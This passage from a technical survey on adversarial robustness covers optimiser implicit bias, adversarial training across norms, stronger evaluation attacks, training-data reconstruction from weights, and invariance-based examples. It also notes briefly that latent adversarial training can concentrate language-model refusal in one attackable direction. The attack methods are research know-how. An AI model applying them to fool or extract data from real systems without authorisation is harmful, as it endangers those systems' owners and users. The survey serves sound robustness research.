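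For any w, some δ reaches this limit exactly. To bring the score to zero, the attacker needs |w·δ| = |w·x|, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

distance under ℓp = |w·x| / ‖w‖_q

The norm q is the dual of p. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every input value by the full amount, so the formula contains the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best attack puts the whole change into the input value whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the formula contains only that weight's absolute value.

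Take an input x with 100 values, the first equal to 1 and the other 99 equal to 0.1, and three classifiers that all give it a positive score:

| Weights w | Score w·x | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| w = x | 1.99 | 0.183 | **1.41** | 1.99 |
| all ones | 10.9 | 0.109 | 1.09 | **10.9** |

For w = x, the score is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 and the weights add up to 10.9, which gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1.99 / 10.9 = 0.183. Each classifier is the best possible under one norm. An attacker who may change every value by 0.15 can fool only the all-ones classifier, and one who may change the values by a total of 1.5 can fool only the first classifier. So an attacker can pick a norm under which the classifier is weak, and a defender who tests under a single norm may never notice the weakness.

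### Which optimiser finds which classifier

Suppose the training set contains just this x, labelled +1, and its mirror image −x, labelled −1. All three classifiers get both right. With the exponential loss, exp(−y w·x), training can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger, so it never settles at a finite solution, and the direction of w is what matters. The gradient with respect to the weights always points along −x. Starting from zero weights, three simple optimisers then behave as follows:

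- Gradient descent steps along x every time, so w stays proportional to x.
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. That is always the first one, so w stays proportional to (1, 0, …, 0).
- Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, so w stays proportional to all ones.

The same data and the same loss therefore produce three classifiers with different weak norms. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, building on a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. All three optimisers are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. Coordinate descent measures that size in ℓ1, gradient descent in ℓ2 and sign gradient descent in ℓ∞. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, steepest descent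 converges to the direction that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary, measured in the dual norm. Coordinate descent thus gives the greatest possible robustness to ℓ∞ changes, gradient descent to ℓ2 changes and sign gradient descent to ℓ1 changes.

The proof assumes the exponential loss, sufficiently small steps and unlimited training time. It guarantees the result only for the training examples. On artificial data with more dimensions than examples, Faghri and colleagues found the predicted match between optimisers and norms. The gaps between optimisers widened as the ratio of dimensions to examples grew.

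Architecture can change the bias too. A two-layer convolutional network without non-linearities can compute only what a linear classifier can, but gradient descent makes its weights converge to a solution with a small ℓ1 norm in the Fourier domain, meaning that the sum of its frequencies' strengths is small. Faghri and colleagues show that, by the same duality, such a network is as robust as possible to changes with a limited Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, which is the strength of the strongest frequency.

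### How adversarial training shifts the bias

These results concern training on clean data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out what happens when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on attacked data instead. In this setting the inner attack has an exact solution. The worst permitted change lowers y w·x by ε‖w‖_q, so the worst-case loss on an example is exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖_q). Provided that some classifier can withstand changes of size ε on all the training examples, the weights converge in direction to the solution of

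minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to y w·x ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖_q for every training example

This is equivalent to minimising ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖_q subject to y w·x ≥ 1, for some positive η that depends on ε. The ℓ2 term comes from the optimiser and the ℓq term from the attack used in training. Every training example is at least ε from the boundary in ℓp distance. As ε approaches the largest value that any classifier could withstand, the solution approaches the most robust classifier under the ℓp norm.

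In the 100-value example, we can solve the problem for ℓ∞ attacks by hand. We subtract ε from each value of x and replace any negative result with zero.

| ε in training | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 0.183 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.245 | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| 0.09 | 0.531 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once ε reaches 0.1, the 99 small weights fall to zero and gradient descent finds the classifier that coordinate descent would have found on clean data. The ℓ∞ distance has grown more than fivefold, but the ℓ1 distance has halved. In this example, adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker who changes only a few values to fool the classifier. Norm-switching attacks on trained image networks exploit a similar weakness.

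Training against ℓ2 attacks can make gradient descent converge much faster, but it doesn't change the final direction, because gradient descent on clean data already converges to the most ℓ2-robust classifier. On clean data, the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with the inverse of that error. Li and colleagues reduced this to roughly the inverse square of the error by setting ε very close to the largest margin the data allow.

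### The cost on new data

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended this result to other forms of steepest descent, in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. If the optimiser measures its steps in ℓr and the training attack has an ℓp limit, the classifier converges to one that minimises

‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_q subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

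The weight λ grows with ε. The choice of optimiser strongly affects the result when ε is small, but all optimisers reach the same result at the largest ε that any classifier can withstand.

Two classifiers can both withstand every permitted change to the training examples and still differ on new examples. To estimate the difference, Tsilivis and colleagues assumed that some fixed set of weights w* labels all the data correctly even under attack. They derived upper bounds on the error for classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm and for classifiers with a small ℓ2 norm. In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ attack adds a term proportional to ε‖w*‖₁ to the ℓ1 bound and a term proportional to ε‖w*‖₂√d to the ℓ2 bound. If d = 512 and w* has four weights of 1 and the rest are 0, these quantities are 4ε and about 45ε. If all 512 weights are 1, both are 512ε.

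The simulations did not follow these bounds closely. When w* and the inputs had few or no zeros, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well from clean training. With ℓ∞ adversarial training and few training examples, however, the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on new data was more than 20 percentage points smaller with coordinate descent, although the bounds had suggested little difference. When w* used most of the coordinates but the inputs were mostly zeros, coordinate descent did no better than gradient descent, so matching the optimiser to the attack norm does not always help, even for linear models.

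Rewriting the model had much the same effect as changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight in w by a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋², so the model could still represent the same classifiers. Gradient descent on the u values then tends towards a w with a small ℓ1 norm, although the proof covers only convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. In the simulations, this model generalised much better under attack than the ordinary linear one.

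### What carries over to deep networks

A version of the distance formula applies approximately to deep networks. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, write m(x) for the gap between the logit of the right class and the highest other logit. If the network is roughly linear within the ε-ball, it withstands all permitted changes when

m(x) > ε · ‖∇m(x)‖_q

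The gradient with respect to the input replaces w. On a surface as uneven as that of the logit-pairing models, the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the rest of the ball, which would make the estimate unreliable.

The link between optimiser and norm is much weaker in networks with several layers than in linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, the optimiser keeps down the same norm that appears in the distance formula. With several layers, the optimiser's bias concerns the norm of all the weights together, which doesn't determine the gradient with respect to the input. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves results about such weight norms for Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, and Muon, which evens out the step for each whole weight matrix. The proofs require smooth networks whose output scales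 as a fixed power of the weights. The common ReLU networks are not smooth, and the paper lists both their case and the consequences for adversarial robustness as open questions.

Experiments confirm that the optimiser matters, but the results differ from what the linear theory would predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.2. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data. On test data, sign gradient descent was 4.11 points better on average over three runs, even though in a linear model it is biased towards ℓ1 robustness. With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. The gap widened with larger ε and fewer training examples.

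Yan and colleagues compared three optimisers on CIFAR-10, training with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy (%) for a small network (PreActResNet-18) and a larger one (WideResNet-34-10), under ℓ∞ attacks and under ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 12. SGD is gradient descent on small batches, and AdamW is a variant of Adam.

| Optimiser | Small, ℓ∞ | Small, ℓ1 | Larger, ℓ∞ | Larger, ℓ1 |
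|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81 | 8.05 | 44.11 | 7.95 |
| AdamW | 39.64 | 10.07 | 42.47 | 4.41 |
| Muon | 43.86 | 10.16 | 46.71 | 4.88 |

AdamW resembles sign gradient descent, so the linear theory suggests it should do worse than SGD under ℓ∞ and better under ℓ1. The small network fits this, but in the larger one AdamW does worse under both norms. Some of these differences may come from tuning rather than implicit bias. SGD did best on ImageNet, but Yan and colleagues suspected that Muon needed a better learning rate and related settings.

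According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), whether Adam resembles sign gradient descent depends on how the learning rate changes during training, and in one regime Adam has a weighted ℓ2 bias instead. Knowing the optimiser is therefore not enough to predict a deep network's weak norm, so an attacker has to try several norms.

### Attacks that use an implicit bias

Faghri and colleagues turned their theory into an attack. It takes the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image, sets the magnitude of every frequency to ε while keeping its phase, and transforms the result back into a change to the image. They ran it on leading CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench. At ε = 20/255, the defences lost nearly all their accuracy, and classifiers trained to withstand image corruptions, without adversarial training, did about as well as adversarially trained ones.

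This is evidence that robustness under the usual norms doesn't extend to a differently shaped limit. It doesn't refute the defences' own claims, because with the scaling in the paper's definition, a change that uses the full limit at every frequency has an ℓ2 length of about 4.3, compared with the usual limit of 0.5. The attack also doesn't target a weakness that the theory predicts, since the theorem identifies the changes that linear convolutional networks resist *best*.

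Attackers more often find the by-products of training through experiment. One example is latent adversarial training, which prepares language models for limited changes to their internal activations and can concentrate refusal in a single direction that an attack can use. The clearest attack built on a proven optimiser bias has a different goal, which is to recover training data from a network's weights. Haim and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, explain how it works. When gradient descent trains a suitable network for long enough, the weights θ approach a point where

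θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ f(x_i; θ), with every λ_i ≥ 0

Here f is the network's output and the x_i are training examples. The attacker knows θ and searches for inputs x_i and multipliers λ_i that satisfy the equation. For a linear classifier, the gradient ∇_θ f is the input itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training examples. The 100-value example is an extreme case, because gradient descent gives w = x and anyone who sees the weights can read off the training input up to its scale. Sign gradient descent gives all-ones weights, which show only that every value was positive.

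Habani and colleagues adapted the attack to other optimisers and tested it on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their main experiments, networks trained with Muon leaked the most, followed by SGD and then Adam, though the order of Muon and SGD changed with the architecture and the amount of data. They explain Adam's resistance by its ℓ∞ bias, which, as in the linear example, makes the optimiser-dependent part of the condition depend only on which weights are largest in absolute value and on their signs.

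Researchers disagree about how well the attack works in practice. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) argues that many different sets of inputs satisfy the original attack's equation, so reconstruction is generally unreliable unless the attacker already knows something about the data. Habani and colleagues nevertheless reconstructed images that looked close to real training examples from Muon-trained networks without using an image prior. They offer no formal guarantee that Adam protects the data, and *Watch Your Step* gives a reason for caution, because a learning-rate schedule that removes Adam's ℓ∞ bias might also remove the protection.

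## Adversarial training under one norm, attacked under another

Because of the dual norm in the distance formula, a linear classifier that resists small changes to every feature (ℓ∞) can be easy to fool with large changes to a few features. Deep networks often have the same weakness. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks produced some of the first robustness figures that held when re-tested, but attackers could still fool the trained networks with changes bounded in a different norm. To contradict the reported robust accuracy, an attack must stay within the defence's own limit and search it more thoroughly.

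### What each limit permits

A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image just meets the usual ℓ∞ limit. But its ℓ2 length is 1.74, far above the usual limit of 0.5, and its ℓ1 length is 96, far above a common limit of 12. The table shows how an attacker could change an image within each limit.

| Limit | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly | Values that can move by 8/255 together |
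|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 = 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 | 254 |
| ℓ1 = 12 | 255/255 | 1/255 | 382 |

Under the ℓ1 limit, twelve values can go from zero to full brightness. Training inside the ℓ∞ ball never includes such an image.

### Sparse changes against ℓ∞-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy for their MNIST network under their strongest attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Their laboratory then invited others to attack it under the same rule. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the rule. They used EAD, a relative of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimises

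c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The ℓ1 term favours changing few pixels. Sharma and Chen made their examples on three undefended networks of the same design and then tested them on the defended one. At one setting, 99.6% of the untargeted examples fooled it. The changes to these images had a mean ℓ1 norm of 58 and a mean ℓ2 norm of 5.8. The largest change that the challenge allowed, 0.3 to each of the 784 pixels, has an ℓ1 norm of 235 and an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. The new changes were therefore smaller on average, in both norms, than changes the network had trained on, though they typically turned at least one pixel from fully black to fully white or the reverse.

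These examples came from other networks, so they don't show how small a successful change could be. When the changes had a mean ℓ1 length of 19, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. Sharma and Chen also tried to fix the weakness by training with a larger ℓ∞ limit, but with limits of 0.4 or above, accuracy fell to about 11% even on clean images, no better than giving every image the same label.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the defended network and found adversarial examples with ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network. One of their attacks, the Pointwise Attack, needs only the network's predicted labels. It adds black and white specks until the network mislabels the image, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong.

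They also pointed out that rounding every pixel to black or white before classification gives about the same ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 rounds back to 0. This defence works under the ℓ∞ limit, but an attacker who is allowed to push a few pixels past 0.5 can defeat it.

### Thresholds and gradient masking

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against each norm separately and compared gradient-based with gradient-free attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 MNIST images, with perturbation limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The gradient-based ℓ1 attack is SLIDE, which they developed because the textbook ℓ1 step changes only one pixel and is very slow. SLIDE changes several of the most influential pixels at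 each step.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, gradient | ℓ1, gradient | ℓ1, gradient-free | ℓ2, gradient | ℓ2, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |

The gradient-free attacks were less effective than the gradient-based ones on the undefended, ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks but far more effective on the ℓ∞-trained network, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Tramèr and Boneh took the worst result over all their ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network had 12.1% accuracy and the undefended one had 12.4%. Under ℓ2 attacks, they had 11.3% and 8.5%. ℓ∞ training therefore added almost no robustness to ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, although testing with gradient-based attacks alone suggested a large gain.

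The cause was in the network's first layer, which had learned to apply thresholds to single pixels. One of the filters in Mądry's MNIST network computes roughly

ReLU( 1.34 · (x − 0.3) )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a black pixel, x = 0 and the filter gives 0. At x = 0.3 it still gives 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot switch it on, and the network really is robust to that attack. At x = 0.8 it gives 0.67. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker may raise a pixel that far, but at x = 0 the filter's gradient is zero and gives no hint about which pixels to raise.

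The ℓ2 results imply that a better optimiser might have made ℓ2 adversarial training produce a much less robust network. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit, the ℓ∞-trained network scores 78.1%, while the network trained against that attack scores only 74.7%. Thresholds like those in the ℓ∞-trained network would therefore have lowered the loss in ℓ2 training further than the solution that training found. But under the worst of all the ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network scores 11.3% and the ℓ2-trained network 71.8%.

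### Training for several norms

Tramèr and Boneh next trained each network against several norms at once. Their "avg" method averages the loss over one attack per norm, while "max" uses only the attack that raises the loss most on each image. They measured union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm, so it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm.

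On MNIST, the better of the two networks reached a union accuracy of 52.4%, compared with at least 71.8% for each specialised network under its own norm. Both multi-norm networks had learned the thresholds and masked the gradient for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, even though both had been trained on these attacks.

The results on CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, were better:

| Trained against | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
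|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

A network that matched both specialists could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The "max" network falls about five points short of that but loses little accuracy on clean images. An attacker who can split the budget between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 change to the same image lowers the network's accuracy a little further, to 58.0%. Mixing different kinds of change can do more damage. The accuracy of another network, trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh combined the two.

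They also proved that the two kinds of robustness can be mutually exclusive. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and an input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature is random, with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 can make the weak features look like those of the other class, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature.

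An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so whatever accuracy it gains under one attack it loses under the other. Its average accuracy under the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far more complicated. The CIFAR-10 network with 61.1% shows that the conflict is only partial for those images at those limits.

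Both methods also need more computation, because every norm needs its own inner attack. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 10 steps for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ1, so training against both took three times as many attack steps as training against ℓ∞ alone. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposed drawing one type of attack at random instead of running them all. Yan and colleagues similarly use one norm for each small batch of images. This removes most of the extra computation, provided that training includes each type often enough.

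### Better searches inside the claimed limit

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) re-tested claims of ℓ1 robustness under the ℓ1 limit and found that earlier attacks had not searched the full set of perturbations it allows.

An adversarial image must lie in the ℓ1-ball and have every value between 0 and 1 (the box). Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD first projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box. Suppose an image has two values, (0.9, 0.5), the ℓ1 limit is 0.5, and the attack's next step would raise the values by 0.6 and 0.4. Projection onto the ball shrinks these increases to 0.35 and 0.15. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, because the value can't exceed 1. The final change of (0.1, 0.15) adds up to 0.25, only half the limit.

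Croce and Hein project onto the intersection of the ball and the box in one operation. In the example, this gives (0.1, 0.4), which uses the whole budget. They prove that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than the two-step projection and often uses more, so the older attacks could not reach parts of the permitted set. The exact projection takes essentially as long to compute as the two-step one.

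The box also changes the best direction for a step. Without it, the steepest ℓ1 step puts the whole budget into one value. With it, no value can move by more than 1, so using a budget of 12 means changing at least 12 values, and more than 24 on average for images with random values. Croce and Hein's attack therefore begins by changing a fifth of all values and changes fewer as it proceeds. It also runs the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the allowed radius and the next 30% in one with twice the allowed radius. The remaining steps use the real limit, starting from a promising point.

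It was combined with three other attacks in an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which lowered several published accuracies for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 limit of 12. Three networks trained for all three norms lost between 3 and 7 points. Two ℓ∞-trained networks lost far more. One fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%. The other had a reported accuracy of 81.2%, but Croce and Hein, who had to retrain it from its published code, measured 15.1%. Two further ℓ∞-trained networks, for which no ℓ1 robustness had been claimed, had accuracies of 4.9% and 8.3%. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had accuracies of 24% to 31%.

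The weak search had also harmed training. Researchers had reported that adversarial training with ordinary ℓ1 PGD produced networks that resisted the attack used in training but little else. One had less than 8% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein suspect this happens because the attack produces changes of nearly constant sparsity, so the network trains on only part of the permitted set. Training with their own attack gave 60.3% robust accuracy, the best result in their comparison. A combination of older attacks lowered this to 59.7%, which they interpret as slight overfitting to the training attack.

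*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) applies a similar idea to ℓ∞ attacks. Its attack runs in cycles of 30 steps. When the true limit is 8/255, the first ten steps of the first cycle may go as far as 12/255. The limit then returns to 8/255, except for one step at 4/255 to help the search escape a local maximum. The excess halves with each cycle, so the next two begin at 10/255 and 9/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true limit and checks whether that copy fools the network, so every success counts under the original threat model.

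This attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, but the margins were small. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images in 10,000, and most of the other differences Pan and colleagues list are about that size. The improvement seems to be more than luck. On one model, the new attack found adversarial examples for 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack still failed on ten of them after a hundred more runs with different random seeds. Without the relaxation, the attack was about level with AutoAttack on the three strongest CIFAR-10 models.

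The larger gain is in speed. AutoAttack needed on average 38 times as many forward passes through the network and 16 times as many backward passes, partly because the new attack has no gradient-free component. Without one, the new attack could be misled by masked gradients. RobustBench excludes the kinds of model on which this is most likely, so its models are a poor test of that risk. Pan and colleagues say the results can be read as complementing AutoAttack.

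Seven years of better attacks have thus only slightly lowered the ℓ∞ robust accuracy claimed for good adversarially trained networks, but attacking the same networks under a different norm can remove most of their accuracy.

### Does a defence have to answer for other norms?

Schott and colleagues described Mądry's network as overfitting to ℓ∞. Tramèr and Boneh called such descriptions "somewhat unfair", because the network did what it was trained to do. On this view, an attack outside the stated threat model shows nothing about the defence. The proof that some kinds of robustness exclude each other supports this view, since a defender may have to choose between them.

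Sharma and Chen had already objected that the ℓ∞ rule "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". An attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to limit the change to each pixel if changing a few pixels by a large amount works as well and is hardly more visible. Croce and Hein add that sparse changes leave most of the image as it was, so they shouldn't alter the classifier's decision either.

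The objection is correct about the reported 89%, but Mądry and colleagues also wrote that their findings suggested "secure neural networks are within reach". An ℓ∞ figure can't support that if a few bright pixels are enough to fool the network. Real attackers, however, aren't bound by ℓ1 or ℓ2 limits either, so training for three norms removes the most obvious alternatives but leaves many others.

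### Several norms and unforeseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

Models trained under ℓ∞ are still less robust under other norms. *Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models and found that accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to the ℓ∞-trained models it examined in detail. The size of this gap depends heavily on the limits chosen. In Croce and Hein's tests, reducing the ℓ1 limit from 12 to 8 raised one ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 16.0%. There is no agreed rule for choosing an ℓ1 limit that corresponds to 8/255 under ℓ∞.

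Training for several norms has made modest progress. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks with a router that chooses among them for each image. It reports a union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, about two points above the better of the two. An attacker can target the router as well as the experts, so these figures would be more convincing after an attack designed for both. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of limits.

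Testing has also advanced, though Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that available benchmarks still don't cover sparse changes. They combine minimum-norm attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ into ensembles with a fixed number of queries to the network. Under ℓ1, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. AutoAttack, the standard test, therefore probably overstates ℓ1 robustness somewhat.

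The evidence is less encouraging for attacks that no norm describes. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considered 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which alter the meaningful content of an image instead of adding noise. It measured how further training of an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network against each attack affected robustness to the others. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. The effect summed over all pairs was negative, so training against more attacks can make a network less robust overall.

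## Attacks inside the norm limit that change what the image shows

Adversarial training rewards a model for giving the same answer for every image in the ε-ball around a training image. This is only desirable if all those images still show the same thing. If the ball is large enough to contain an image of another class, a perfectly robust model misclassifies that image. The usual test, robust accuracy, counts this mistake as correct because it compares the model's answer with the original image's label. An attacker can therefore cause errors that the test misses without exceeding the stated limit or switching norms.

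### Two kinds of adversarial example

Defining this failure requires a standard for what a changed image really shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle O, which gives each input the class that people would assign to it, or no class if people could not label it. Let f be the model and x an image that it classifies correctly. An input x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε is then

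- a **sensitivity-based** adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x*) = O(x);
- an **invariance-based** adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) is a different class from O(x).

PGD, AutoAttack and the minimum-norm attacks all search for sensitivity-based examples. The limit ε also matters for invariance-based examples, because without it an attacker could take any ordinary digit that the model mistakes for an 8 and present it as a modified version of an 8.

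*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by the same team (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives simple cases. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it is wrong about every input of another class. Rounding MNIST pixels to black or white, which gives high ℓ∞ robustness, has a milder form of the same fault. If an attacker adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, rounding deletes the strokes and the classifier still labels the image a 1.

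Jacobsen and colleagues also studied an artificial task with 500 coordinates, in which a classifier must predict whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Their classifier estimates a point's length from 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten. It classifies nearly every ordinary test point correctly. On a typical inner point, the ten ignored coordinates have a combined length of about 0.14. Raising this to 0.84 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output. Points on the outer sphere are vulnerable to the opposite attack, which shifts length into the ignored coordinates until the output changes to "inner", while the point stays on the outer sphere. Each attack works on only one of the spheres, so a test that uses only one attack misses half the errors.

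### Why one limit can't prevent both failures

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this conflict is unavoidable for norm limits in general. Write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. The argument then has three steps:

1. Norms do not match human similarity. For some images, a change that alters the class is smaller than another change that leaves it alone. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis ball in which nearly invisible noise has an ℓ2 length of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry takes only 23.2.
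2. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the larger, harmless change lies outside the ball. Training did not cover it, so the model may be too sensitive to it.
3. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the image of the other class lies inside the ball. A model that is robust throughout the ball gives it the old label.

Step 3 follows from the definitions, but the failure in step 2 is only possible, not certain. Robustness within a norm ball therefore can't guarantee protection against both failures. This doesn't rule out a classifier that gets both images right, since people do. How much the conflict matters in practice depends on how many images have an ε*(x) below the limits that researchers use.

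A better measure of distance could avoid the problem if it placed every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. With that measure, one could store a single labelled image per class and correctly classify every new image by giving it the label of the nearest stored one.

### Building the changed digits

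They tested the argument on MNIST, because it was the only dataset on which networks resisted fairly large changes. Their attack does not use the model. It takes a test image, such as an 8, and compares it with all the training images of other digits, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then picks the closest match and changes the 8 to resemble it.

The ℓ0 version of the attack groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. An image generator scores how much each result looks like the intended digit. This halves the average number of changed pixels, to 25.9 out of 784 for the successful examples. The ℓ∞ version moves every pixel towards the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also made examples by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

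Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of images, and the ℓ∞ attack on 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. The handmade images succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automatic attack's success rate greatly understates what is possible within the larger limit.

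The 55% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 of the 100 images kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus, which would make 107 images. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes, which would bring the total to 100.

### How often the models disagreed with people

The table shows how often each model gave the new human label to images whose label had changed. An asterisk marks attacks outside the limit the defence was designed for. Schott and colleagues proposed the ABS model as an alternative to adversarial training, and Binary-ABS is a version that rounds the pixels.

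| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every defended model agrees with people less often than the undefended one. However, the column for ε = 0.3 is based on only about twenty images, and the result depends on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ ones, which is no better than several of the defended models.

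Tramèr and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by training the same architecture against ℓ∞ attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with higher limits agreed less often with people about the changed digits, and even those trained with a limit below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. The unwanted invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, but it was still more likely than an undefended network to miss a change of class at 0.3 or above.

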